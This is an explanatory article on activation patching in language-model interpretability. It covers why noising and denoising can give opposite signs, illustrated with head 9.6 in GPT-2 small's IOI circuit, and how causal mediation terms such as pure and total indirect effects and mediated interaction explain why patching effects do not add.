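# Non-additive and sign-reversing effects in activation patching

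## How activation patching works and what a wrong-signed result is

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behavior. A researcher runs the model on one input and saves an internal value (an activation), then runs the model on a second input with the saved value in place of the one the model would have computed there. The change in output is an estimate of that part's contribution. The method is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. It is based on causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) dates the wide use of activation patching on language models to 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to score single neurons and attention heads.

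If a part of a model helps it reach an answer, replacing that part's value with its value from an unrelated input should weaken the model's preference for the answer. It usually does, but sometimes the preference gets stronger. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The model's attention head 9.6 copies a name from earlier in the sentence into the prediction, and it is mostly the right name. Replacing the head's output with its output on a sentence about other people raised the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.47 over 1000 pairs of sentences, on a scale where the preference is normally near 3.6. The reverse swap, which puts the head's normal output into the run on the other sentence, also raised the preference for the right name, by 1.09. The first experiment therefore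 suggests that 9.6 hinders the model, while the reverse experiment ranks it as the second most helpful of the model's 144 attention heads.

A patch is wrong-signed when it moves the output away from the output of the run that supplied the patched value. Several different things can cause this, and distinguishing them requires some terminology.

### The parts of the model

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each of its 12 layers takes that vector as input and adds something to it. Attention heads, 12 to a layer, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a head "attends to" the tokens it draws most from. MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the last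 token into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Researchers number heads by layer and by their place within it, both starting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

Components add their outputs to a shared stream, so patching one head changes both that head's own addition and the stream that every later component reads. Those later components may then write something different. An ordinary patch measures the combined effect.

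### One patch, step by step

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The clean prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names, "Alice and Bob went to the store; Carol gave a drink to". The measure in every run is the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The numbers in this example are invented.

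1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every head. The logit difference is 4.0.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save those outputs too. Nothing now favors Mary over John, and the logit difference is 0.0.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with its clean value from step 1. Let everything after that head recompute. The logit difference is now 1.2.

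This is denoising, and the effect is 1.2 − 0.0 = +1.2. Some papers, including *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), report the effect as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs, here 1.2 / 4.0 = 0.3. This puts most results between 0 and 1.

Noising instead runs the model on the clean prompt with the head's corrupted value. If the logit difference drops from 4.0 to 2.5, the effect is clean minus patched, or +1.5. Reversing the order of subtraction gives both experiments the same sign convention, in which a positive effect means that the component's clean value supports the behavior.

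| Patch | Logit difference before | After | Effect | Output moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, expected sign | 0.0 | 1.2 | +1.2 | toward the clean run |
| Noising, expected sign | 4.0 | 2.5 | +1.5 | toward the corrupted run |
| Denoising, wrong sign | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | away from the clean run |
| Noising, wrong sign | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | away from the corrupted run |

Papers use different sign conventions. Many plot the raw change in logit difference, so a helpful head has a negative value under noising. Readers have to check the convention before comparing results from two papers.

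The +1.2 and the +1.5 differ, even though they belong to the same head, because denoising tests the head while the rest of the model runs on the corrupted sentence, and noising tests it while the rest runs on the clean one. Mediation analysis treats these as separate quantities, the pure and the total indirect effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe denoising as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it, and warn that neither result implies the other.

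*PatchLens* (2026) explains to non-experts that the basic experiment takes two prompts and three forward passes, and that researchers repeat it across layers, positions and prompt pairs.

The logit difference is the usual measure because components that raise both names' logits equally don't affect it, and because a component's addition to the residual stream changes it by a roughly fixed amount. The sign of a change in it can be misleading, though, since the difference can rise when the logit for "Mary" rises or when the logit for "John" falls. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when the corrupted run strongly favors the wrong answer, a patch that merely damages the model will look helpful.

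### Other replacement values, and patching a single route

The replacement activation does not have to come from a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation uses its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its value on another actual input, so noising is a form of resample ablation. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the average value as a constant, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name belongs in the slot but removes the information about which name it is. Still, no single input produces the mean. Another option is to corrupt the input by adding random Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent chosen tokens.

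Path patching restricts the routes through which a patched value can affect the output. To measure a head's direct effect on the output, Wang and colleagues gave that head its value from the corrupted sentence, held every other head at its clean value, and let only the MLPs recompute, so later heads could not respond to the change. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of routes through a network. For head 9.6, patching in the corrupted value along the direct route causes a large drop in logit difference, while ordinary noising causes a rise. Most of that difference probably comes from how later heads respond to the change in 9.6.

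### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for a behavior. Wang and colleagues traced a circuit for IOI backward from the output and found 26 heads. Over 100,000 sentences, the model's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of them. The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

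| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy each token's identity onto the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier token |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name (S is the subject, John) |
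| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Act on the output mainly once the name movers are gone |

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and its circuit may not carry over even to other GPT-2 models. Wang and colleagues found that in GPT-2 medium, some of the heads acting directly on the output do not attend to the two names at all. Researchers still use the small model, partly for convenience. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to compare with.

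The better reason is that Wang and colleagues checked the circuit by removing heads in groups as well as singly. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and they found the backup heads by looking for what had compensated. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that group knockouts are no longer standard practice, and they regard the IOI circuit as the nearest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. The circuit is still imperfect. On its own, it reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference, but when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model diverge, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference.

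### Two assumptions behind the usual reading

Components add their outputs to a common stream, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise that most patching effects are "linear and additive in logit space". Readers of a patching plot tend to assume this, so if one head scores 1.0 and another 0.5, they expect the pair to score 1.5. But Heimersheim and Nanda also name exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the current logit difference. The three name movers are a large exception. Their denoising effects, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured them, sum to 4.48, which is more than the model's average logit difference on the task, while their noising effects sum to 0.20. The two totals would match if effects simply added.

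The other assumption is that the sign of an effect shows the component's function, so components with positive effects promote the behavior and those with negative effects oppose it. Researchers rarely state this in print, but Rana (2026) does in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. Under Rana's rule, if inserting activations from a run without some instruction lowers a word's probability, "those layers normally suppress the target." In Rana's data, the same layers would count as suppressing the target on some prompts and promoting it on others.

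### Four comparisons in which a sign can be wrong

To call a sign wrong is to compare it with something, and papers do not always say with what.

The simplest comparison is with the total effect, which is the clean output minus the corrupted output. Moving from the three-name sentence to the clean one raises the logit difference, and the negative name movers counteract that rise. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report effects of −1.61 under denoising and −1.25 under noising for head 10.7, and −0.85 and −0.83 for head 11.10. Each head's effect is negative in both directions, so here it seems fair to say that these heads work against the behavior. Such heads also distort circuit scores. A proposed circuit that omits them along with half of the helpful heads can appear to recover the full behavior, which Heimersheim and Nanda call an unsolved problem.

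A component's effect can also change sign with the state of the other components while the sentences stay the same. The effect of head 9.6 is positive when the rest of the model works from the corrupted sentence and negative when it works from the clean one. Removing particular heads can also flip the sign. When the three name movers are removed, the noising effect of 10.7 goes from −1.25 to +0.27, and that of the backup head 11.2 goes from −0.36 to +0.24. No single number describes what these heads contribute, and 10.7, which seemed to oppose the behavior consistently, does so only when certain other heads are intact.

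In a reversal between inputs, the same patch has opposite effects on different prompts. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, for one-word answers while forbidding the obvious word, then replaced the residual stream at the answer position with its value from a run without the prohibition. On 125 prompts where the model had obeyed, the forbidden word's probability rose by as much as 0.38. On 125 where it had disobeyed, the probability fell by as much as 0.15. This reversal need not involve a wrong-signed patch. The model computes its answer entirely from the stream at that position after the last layer, so patching it there reproduces the output of the run without the prohibition. The fall at that layer means that in this sample of failures the prohibition had, on average, made the forbidden word more likely. The total effect of removing the prohibition had therefore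 changed sign, and so the patch's effect did too.

Finally, a sign can depend on the corruption method and the metric. Head 0.10 helps with the IOI task by flagging the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in two ways, by swapping it for the other name and by adding Gaussian noise to its vector. Head 0.10 came out as harmful only with the noise, clearly by probability and less clearly by logit difference. They tentatively suggest that the noise puts the model in a state that never occurs with ordinary text, and the head's usual attention pattern does largely vanish under noise. The metric can also hide a negative sign. In their name-swap experiment, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no denoising patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The negative name mover 11.10 stood out from the other heads by logit difference,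 which has no such floor, but not by probability.

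## Natural direct and indirect effects in a neural network

The effect of head 9.6 has opposite signs under noising and denoising because each compares a different pair of runs. Causal mediation analysis has a name for each comparison and an exact formula that connects them. Epidemiologists and statisticians developed these definitions for treatments and diseases. In a neural network, the change of input is the treatment, the component is the mediator (the intermediate variable), and the output score is the outcome.

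### Four runs and six effects

Let a be the clean input and a' the corrupted one. M is the component under study, and M(a) and M(a') are its activations on those two inputs, respectively. Y is the output measure, usually the logit difference. Y(a, M(a')) is the value of Y on the clean input when the researcher replaces the component's activation with M(a'). In an ordinary run, the component's activation comes from the same input as the network's other activations, so Y(a) is short for Y(a, M(a)).

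The running example is a toy model in which the component contributes m and the rest of the model contributes b. Both are 0 on the corrupted input and 1 on the clean input, and the output is Y = m + 2b − 2mb. Each input can be run with either value of m, which gives four possible runs.

| Run | Input | Component's value | Output | Toy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Y(a) | 1 |
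| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y(a') | 0 |
| Denoising | corrupted | clean | Y(a', M(a)) | 1 |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | Y(a, M(a')) | 2 |

The last two runs are mixed, and the effects are differences between the four outputs.

| Effect | Definition | What changes | Toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(a) − Y(a') | Input and component together | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | The component, with the rest corrupted | 1 |
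| Total indirect effect (TIE) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | The component, with the rest clean | −1 |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') | The rest, with the component corrupted | 2 |
| Total direct effect (TDE) | Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) | The rest, with the component clean | 0 |
| Mediated interaction (INT) | Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') | | −2 |

There are two ways to get from the corrupted run to the clean one in two steps. Changing the component first and then the rest gives TE = PIE + TDE. Changing the rest first and then the component gives TE = PDE + TIE. Both sums are exact. PIE + PDE usually misses the total, because both of those effects start from the corrupted run and neither includes what happens when the two changes meet. Subtracting them from the total shows what is missing:

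TE − PIE − PDE = [Y(a) − Y(a')] − [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')] − [Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')]

= Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = INT

So TE = PIE + PDE + INT. The same four terms also group as [Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))] − [Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')], which is TIE − PIE, so TIE = PIE + INT. These identities hold for any model and each sentence pair, and also for averages over pairs because they involve only sums and differences.

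The interaction term, INT, can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the proteins work alone, so the PDE and the PIE are both zero. The patient recovers when both are present, so all of the recovery is INT. The TIE (the effect through the proteins) and the TDE (the drug's direct effect) each equal the full recovery, so adding them would count it twice.

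### A component that helps when restored and when removed

The interaction is positive in the drug example, but in the toy model it is negative and large enough to make the TIE negative even though the PIE is positive. Denoising raises the output from 0 to 1 and noising raises it from 1 to 2, so restoring the component and removing it both help. The decomposition still holds, since the total effect is PIE + PDE + INT = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and the TIE is PIE + INT = 1 − 2 = −1.

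Collecting the terms in m shows that raising m from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1 − 2b. This change is +1 when the rest of the model is in its corrupted state and −1 when it is in its clean state. The two indirect effects average to zero, the same score that a component that does nothing would get.

If the PIE is positive, a negative interaction makes the TIE smaller than the PIE, and the TIE becomes negative when the interaction is larger in size than the PIE. For a single sentence pair, this reversal remains under any change of scale that keeps the outputs in the same order, because the sign of each effect depends only on which of two outputs is higher. However, switching from a logit difference to a ratio of probabilities can change the size of INT or make it nonzero where it was zero.

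Head 9.6 is a real counterpart. With the interaction and 95% confidence intervals added, the averages from Vaidvanathan and colleagues are:

| Quantity for head 9.6 | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| PIE (denoising) | +1.085 ± 0.058 |
| INT | −1.558 ± 0.065 |
| TIE (noising) | −0.473 ± 0.029 |

Since TE = PDE + TIE, the PDE is 0.473 larger than the total effect. GPT-2 small therefore gains more from the clean sentence when head 9.6 is held at its corrupted value than when the head is free to respond. The effect of the neighboring name mover 9.9 nearly reverses sign. Its PIE is +2.575 and its INT is −2.281, which leaves a TIE of +0.294.

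The intervals are for the averages, and individual pairs vary much more. The interval widths imply a standard deviation across pairs of about 0.94 for head 9.6's PIE and 0.47 for its TIE. If both are roughly normally distributed, at least seven in ten pairs show the reversal individually, so it probably doesn't come from averaging over dissimilar sentences. Five of the other heads in the 26-head IOI circuit (9.0, 8.6, 0.1, 0.10 and 2.2) also have an average PIE and TIE of opposite sign, though usually one of the two is close to zero. Head 0.1 has the clearest reversal in the other direction, with a PIE of −0.142 and a TIE of +0.181.

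It would be easy to say that 9.6 reverses because its interaction is strongly negative. But −1.558 is just −0.473 minus 1.085, so this repeats the observation in different words. The algebra records the reversal without explaining it. The toy model shows how much it leaves open, because its formula has two natural readings:

- Y = m + 2b(1 − m). The component adds 1 and switches off a contribution of 2 from the rest of the model.
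- Y = 2b + m(1 − 2b). The rest of the model always contributes 2, and the component adds 1 in one context and subtracts 1 in the other.

These are the same function, so measuring the four outputs cannot distinguish them. But they describe different mechanisms, and someone who wanted to edit the model would need to know which one it uses. For head 9.6, deciding between them requires experiments on the later heads that may be responding to it.

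### Where the definitions come from

James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect in 1992. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, explain them with a trial of an anti-smoking program. Suppose that quitting reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. The pure direct effect is the reduction in heart attacks if everybody quit, rather than going on smoking, but each person's blood pressure stayed where it would have been had they gone on smoking. The total indirect effect is the rest of the reduction in heart attacks.

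Before 2001, researchers estimated direct and indirect effects with linear models, in which INT is always zero and the indirect effect equals the total effect minus the direct effect. Outside linear models, it was unclear what an indirect effect was. Holding the mediator constant blocks the indirect path and leaves the direct one, but there is no variable to hold constant that would block the direct path. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defined the indirect effect by withholding the treatment and setting the mediator to the value it would have taken under treatment.

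In Pearl's example, a drug for a disease causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The indirect effect is how much the outcome would change if patients went without the drug but each took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. In the notation above this is Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), the PIE, and Pearl named it the *natural* indirect effect. "Natural" distinguishes it from a *controlled* effect, for which the experimenter gives everybody the same dose of aspirin.

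Pearl also proved that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from drug to no drug. This is equivalent to TE = PDE + TIE, because the indirect effect of the reverse change, Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a), is the TIE with its sign flipped.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele later named the interaction term "mediated interaction". *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes it as the same contrast of four outputs used here. Mediated interaction is one part of a four-way division of the total effect, which also includes a controlled direct effect and a "reference interaction" that depends on the level at which the experimenter fixes the mediator. If that level is M(a'), the reference interaction is zero, the controlled direct effect becomes the PDE, and the division reduces to TE = PIE + PDE + INT. Ikram and VanderWeele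 (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that mediated interaction can carry clinical information of its own, though they observe that statisticians often regard it as a nuisance.

### One name for two effects

"Natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl uses it for the PIE, which denoising measures, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues use it for the TIE, which noising measures. They cite Pearl in their main definition, but note in a footnote that Pearl held the treatment at its baseline and that they follow VanderWeele's usage because noising is more common in practice. This usage is standard in parts of epidemiology. For example, *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* adds mediated interaction to the PIE and calls the sum the natural indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*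 avoids the ambiguity by putting "pure" or "total" in front of every natural effect.

| This terminology | Pearl | Vaidvanathan and colleagues | *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect | Pure natural indirect effect |
| TIE | Natural indirect effect of the reverse change, sign flipped | Natural indirect effect | Total natural indirect effect |
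| PDE | Natural direct effect | Pure direct effect | Pure natural direct effect |
| TDE | Natural direct effect of the reverse change, sign flipped | (no name) | Total natural direct effect |

For head 9.6, the natural indirect effect is therefore +1.085 by Pearl's definition and −0.473 by Vaidvanathan and colleagues' definition, so a reader who doesn't check the formula can get the sign wrong.

The term "direct effect" is also ambiguous. In mediation analysis, the cause is the input, so a direct effect runs from the input to the output by any route that avoids the component. In much of the work on language models, the cause is the component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines the total effect of intervening on a component as the change in output when everything downstream can change in response, and the direct effect as the part that reaches the output without passing through later layers.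 Wang and colleagues measured this kind of direct effect for head 9.6. It is part of the head's indirect effect in Pearl's sense and is unrelated to the PDE.

Which effect counts as "pure" and which as "total" also depends on which input the researcher treats as the baseline. If the clean and corrupted sentences trade labels, the new PIE is the old TIE with its sign flipped, the new TIE is the old PIE with its sign flipped, and INT is unchanged. Vaidvanathan and colleagues read TIE = PIE + INT as saying that the PIE is the effect that flows only through the component, and that the noising result is that effect with interaction mixed in. One can equally well write PIE = TIE − INT and say that denoising leaves out the interaction. In medicine the untreated state is an obvious baseline, but neither of the two sentences is more normal for the model than the other, so there seems to be no general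 reason to think that the PIE is the component's real effect and the TIE a distorted version of it.

### Why these effects are hard to measure in people

Computing the PIE for a patient requires knowing how much aspirin they would take on the drug, and then observing them without the drug but with that amount of aspirin. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with pointing out that this requires testing the same people twice. A randomized trial gives the drug to one group and withholds it from another, so it never shows how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated. Randomizing the aspirin as well reveals only controlled effects, in which the experimenter sets the aspirin dose.

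Statisticians can fill the gap by assuming that the outcome a patient would have under treatment with a given dose of aspirin is independent of the dose that patient would take if untreated, perhaps after adjusting for other measured variables. With this assumption, and without unmeasured confounding, ordinary data are enough to calculate the average natural effects. It is called a cross-world assumption because it relates what would happen if a patient were treated to what would happen if the same patient weren't. Richardson and Rotnitzky point out that no randomized experiment could observe both quantities, even in principle, so no experiment can test whether they are independent. Relying on the assumption therefore breaks with an old rule in statistics, "no causation without manipulation".

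Robins and Thomas Richardson calculated upper and lower bounds on the PDE that need no cross-world assumption. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory that does not refer to cross-world quantities, so that future randomized trials could test claims about mediation.

A researcher can run the same sentence through a neural network repeatedly, and the model starts from the same state every time. The researcher can therefore directly measure both Y(a', M(a)), by denoising, and Y(a, M(a')), by noising. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, two unpatched runs and 288 patched runs per sentence pair give every effect in the table for every head. The only statistical uncertainty is whether the chosen sentences represent the task.

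The inserted value must be one that the component takes on the other input, so mean ablation defines neither a PIE nor an INT, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out. Fixing a head at its mean, or at zero, in both the clean and the corrupted run would measure something closer to Pearl's controlled direct effect.

### What remains hard: the bypass and the downstream response

Even when an effect can be calculated exactly, its meaning can still be unclear. One complication in a transformer is that information can bypass any component. Head 9.6 reads the residual stream entering layer 9, but that stream also continues past the head to all later layers. The outputs of the other eleven heads in layer 9 bypass it too. Similarly, the stream that an MLP reads also continues past it.

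In data about people, this structure would make the effect impossible to determine. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, asked when experiments can reveal the effect that a cause has through only some of its causal routes. They used the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can lead to pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients got only the antibiotics they would have received without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so the answer depends on the pneumonia a patient would have with AZT for the direct route and without AZT for the antibiotic route. No patient can be in both conditions at once, and Avin and colleagues proved that even a complete set of experiments cannot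 determine the answer. The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered, because in their model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

A variable in the position of pneumonia is called a recanting witness because it has to take one value along one route and a different value along the other. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream puts every component of a transformer in this situation. Computing the PIE of 9.6 requires the head to read the clean stream while the later layers receive the corrupted stream that bypasses the head. They therefore suspect that patching doesn't isolate what a component contributes.

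Avin and colleagues proved that the effect cannot be recovered from experiments that set whole variables. A patching experiment can do more, because the researcher computes the stream twice and sends one version into the head and the other around it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' proof shows that denoising gives the effect along routes through the component exactly. The recanting witness therefore explains why there are two effects, the PIE and the TIE, without making either wrong. The bypass has to carry one version of the stream, and the component's effect can depend on which version that is.

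The other complication is that later components can respond to the patch. For head 9.6, these are 24 heads and three MLPs, and both its PIE and its TIE include their responses. If 9.6 writes "Mary" into the residual stream and a later head responds by lowering the score for "Mary", that reduction is part of 9.6's indirect effect. A head could therefore have a negative TIE even though everything it writes supports the right answer.

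Pearl's 2001 paper contained a way to separate these routes. To find the effect along chosen arrows in a causal graph, the method gives each variable the treated values of its inputs along those arrows and the untreated values along all the others, then computes the outcome. Pearl left open when data on people could identify such an effect, and Avin and colleagues answered that question four years later. In a network, path patching carries out essentially this procedure. It can divide a head's indirect effect into the part that goes directly from the head to the output and the part that passes through later components. The result still depends on the context the researcher chooses, meaning the values assigned to the remaining routes.

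### The first use on language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias in GPT-2. They recognized that a researcher can observe the same sentence under any intervention, which is impossible with a patient. They used Pearl's definitions, so their natural indirect effect is the PIE. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 small gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

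For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", replaced "she" with "he", and measured how the model's preference between two continuations changed. They patched the head's pattern of attention from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence, rather than the head's output. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. They found this surprising because the model is so nonlinear, and showed that it follows if the indirect effect is the same whether the rest of the model has the original or the altered sentence. In this report's terms, the condition is that TIE equals PIE and INT is zero.

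They also checked the condition by fitting a straight line to the two effects across all heads and examples in one dataset. The line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78. The effects therefore agree well on average, but 22% of the variance in one is unexplained by the other, so individual heads could still have interacted on individual sentences. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the small interaction to the small edit, since changing a single pronoun barely changes the activations. The three unrelated names in the IOI experiment change much more. The 2020 result is therefore weak evidence that interaction is small in general.

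In the same paper, Vig and colleagues found a large failure of additivity of another kind, among neurons. In GPT-2 small, on the nurse-type sentences, the effects of patching neurons separately summed to 4.0, while patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons work synergistically. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects came within about 11% of the effect of patching all the heads at once.

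Part of that gap comes from the measure. A ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the logit difference, so contributions that add in logits multiply in the ratio. If two neurons each raise the logit difference by 1 and neither influences the other, each has an effect of 1.72 on this measure. Those effects sum to 3.44, but the joint effect is 6.39. The attention experiment hardly shows this distortion because its total effect was only about 0.25 in the same model, and the exponential is nearly linear for changes that small.

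## Why patching effects do not add up

Contributions multiply when effects are measured as a ratio of probabilities, which explains part of the gap that Vig and colleagues found between the effects of single neurons and the effect of all neurons together. The logit difference removes that distortion, but the effects of heads in GPT-2 small don't add up on that scale either. One reason is that later layers respond to the whole residual stream, so a change from one component can alter the effect of a change from another.

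### One component against the rest of the model

Consider the residual stream at the point where a component M writes to it, and let z' be its value there on the corrupted input. Giving M its clean activation moves the stream by a vector δ_M. Giving clean values to everything that bypasses M moves it by another vector, δ_B. Let Ψ be the function that the rest of the network computes from this stream, ending in the logit difference. The four runs are then the corners of a parallelogram:

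- corrupted run: Ψ(z')
- denoising run: Ψ(z' + δ_M)
- noising run: Ψ(z' + δ_B)
- clean run: Ψ(z' + δ_M + δ_B)

In these terms, INT (the TIE minus the PIE) is the effect of the step δ_M with a clean bypass minus its effect with a corrupted one:

INT = [Ψ(z' + δ_B + δ_M) − Ψ(z' + δ_B)] − [Ψ(z' + δ_M) − Ψ(z')]

The two brackets can differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction of δ_M changes as the stream moves along δ_B. The rate of that change is a second derivative. Vaidvanathan and colleagues integrate it over the parallelogram and get

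INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ (the matrix of its second derivatives), averaged over the parallelogram. This gives a bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the largest curvature of Ψ anywhere in the parallelogram)

In the toy model Y = m + 2b − 2mb, the mixed second derivative is −2 everywhere and both steps have length 1, so the formula gives INT = −2, which matches the result from the four runs. The derivation assumes that Ψ is smooth, as are the usual parts of a language model (softmax, layer normalization and the common activation functions).

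INT is zero if the component has the same activation on both inputs, or if the bypass does. It is also zero if the effects of the two steps add, as when Ψ is a linear function plus a constant. Curvature alone doesn't create an interaction. If Ψ were m² + b², it would curve in both directions, but changing m would have the same effect for every b. The bound therefore limits the size of an interaction but doesn't imply that there is one.

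Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested how INT depends on distance by moving the patched activation of six IOI heads gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, with a negative sign for the name mover 9.9 and a positive one for the S-inhibition head 8.6. The bypass displacement stays fixed in this experiment, so the formula predicts a straight line only if the average curvature stays about the same along the way, as it apparently does for these six heads.

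When the two prompts themselves become more alike, both displacements shrink. With similar curvature, halving both would cut INT to a quarter, while the component's own effect would fall only by about half. Close prompts should therefore make noising and denoising agree. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, over all heads in GPT-2 small, mostly follows this pattern:

| Task and corruption | Rank correlation of TIE and PIE |
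|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than, the year's last two digits changed to 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. The corruption changes only two digits, yet the correlation is about as low as when it swaps in three new names. The number of changed words is a poor guide to the distance between activations, which is the distance that matters. The correlation is lower still in larger models, at only 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than. Some of this disagreement may concern heads that hardly matter, because a rank correlation gives heads with tiny effects as much weight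 as important ones.

Choosing closer prompts as a remedy changes which mechanism the experiment can detect. Swapping the two names in an IOI sentence leaves a repeated name in place, so the heads that detect repetition have less to respond to. Noising with that corruption would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, whereas noising with three unrelated names ranks induction head 5.5 second among all 144 heads.

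Researchers can see what happens without the curvature by patching artificial models. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the true circuit in advance and can use it to grade circuit-finding methods. It stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A patched variable can interact with its bypass only if a later operation also uses something else that the corruption changed, for instance by comparing two counts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran 129 such programs. In 99 of them, INT stayed below 0.00001 in size for every component and input they tried. The other 30 showed some interaction, but it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect. A circuit-finding method can therefore score well on these programs without being tested much on interaction.

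### Mediated interaction in epidemiology

The sum TE = PDE + PIE + INT is the three-way decomposition that VanderWeele published in 2013. A year later, VanderWeele (2014), in *A unification of mediation and interaction*, extended it to the four-way division and showed that earlier decompositions are special cases. The four-way version is easiest to read when the treatment and the mediator are both either 0 or 1. Let Y₁₀ be the outcome with treatment 1 and mediator 0, and so on, and let M₁ and M₀ be the mediator's values with and without treatment. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* lists what each part is due to:

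| Part | Formula | Due to |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ | Neither mediation nor interaction |
| Reference interaction | (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀) × M₀ | Interaction only |
| Mediated interaction | (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀) × (M₁ − M₀) | Both |
| Pure indirect effect | (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) × (M₁ − M₀) | Mediation only |

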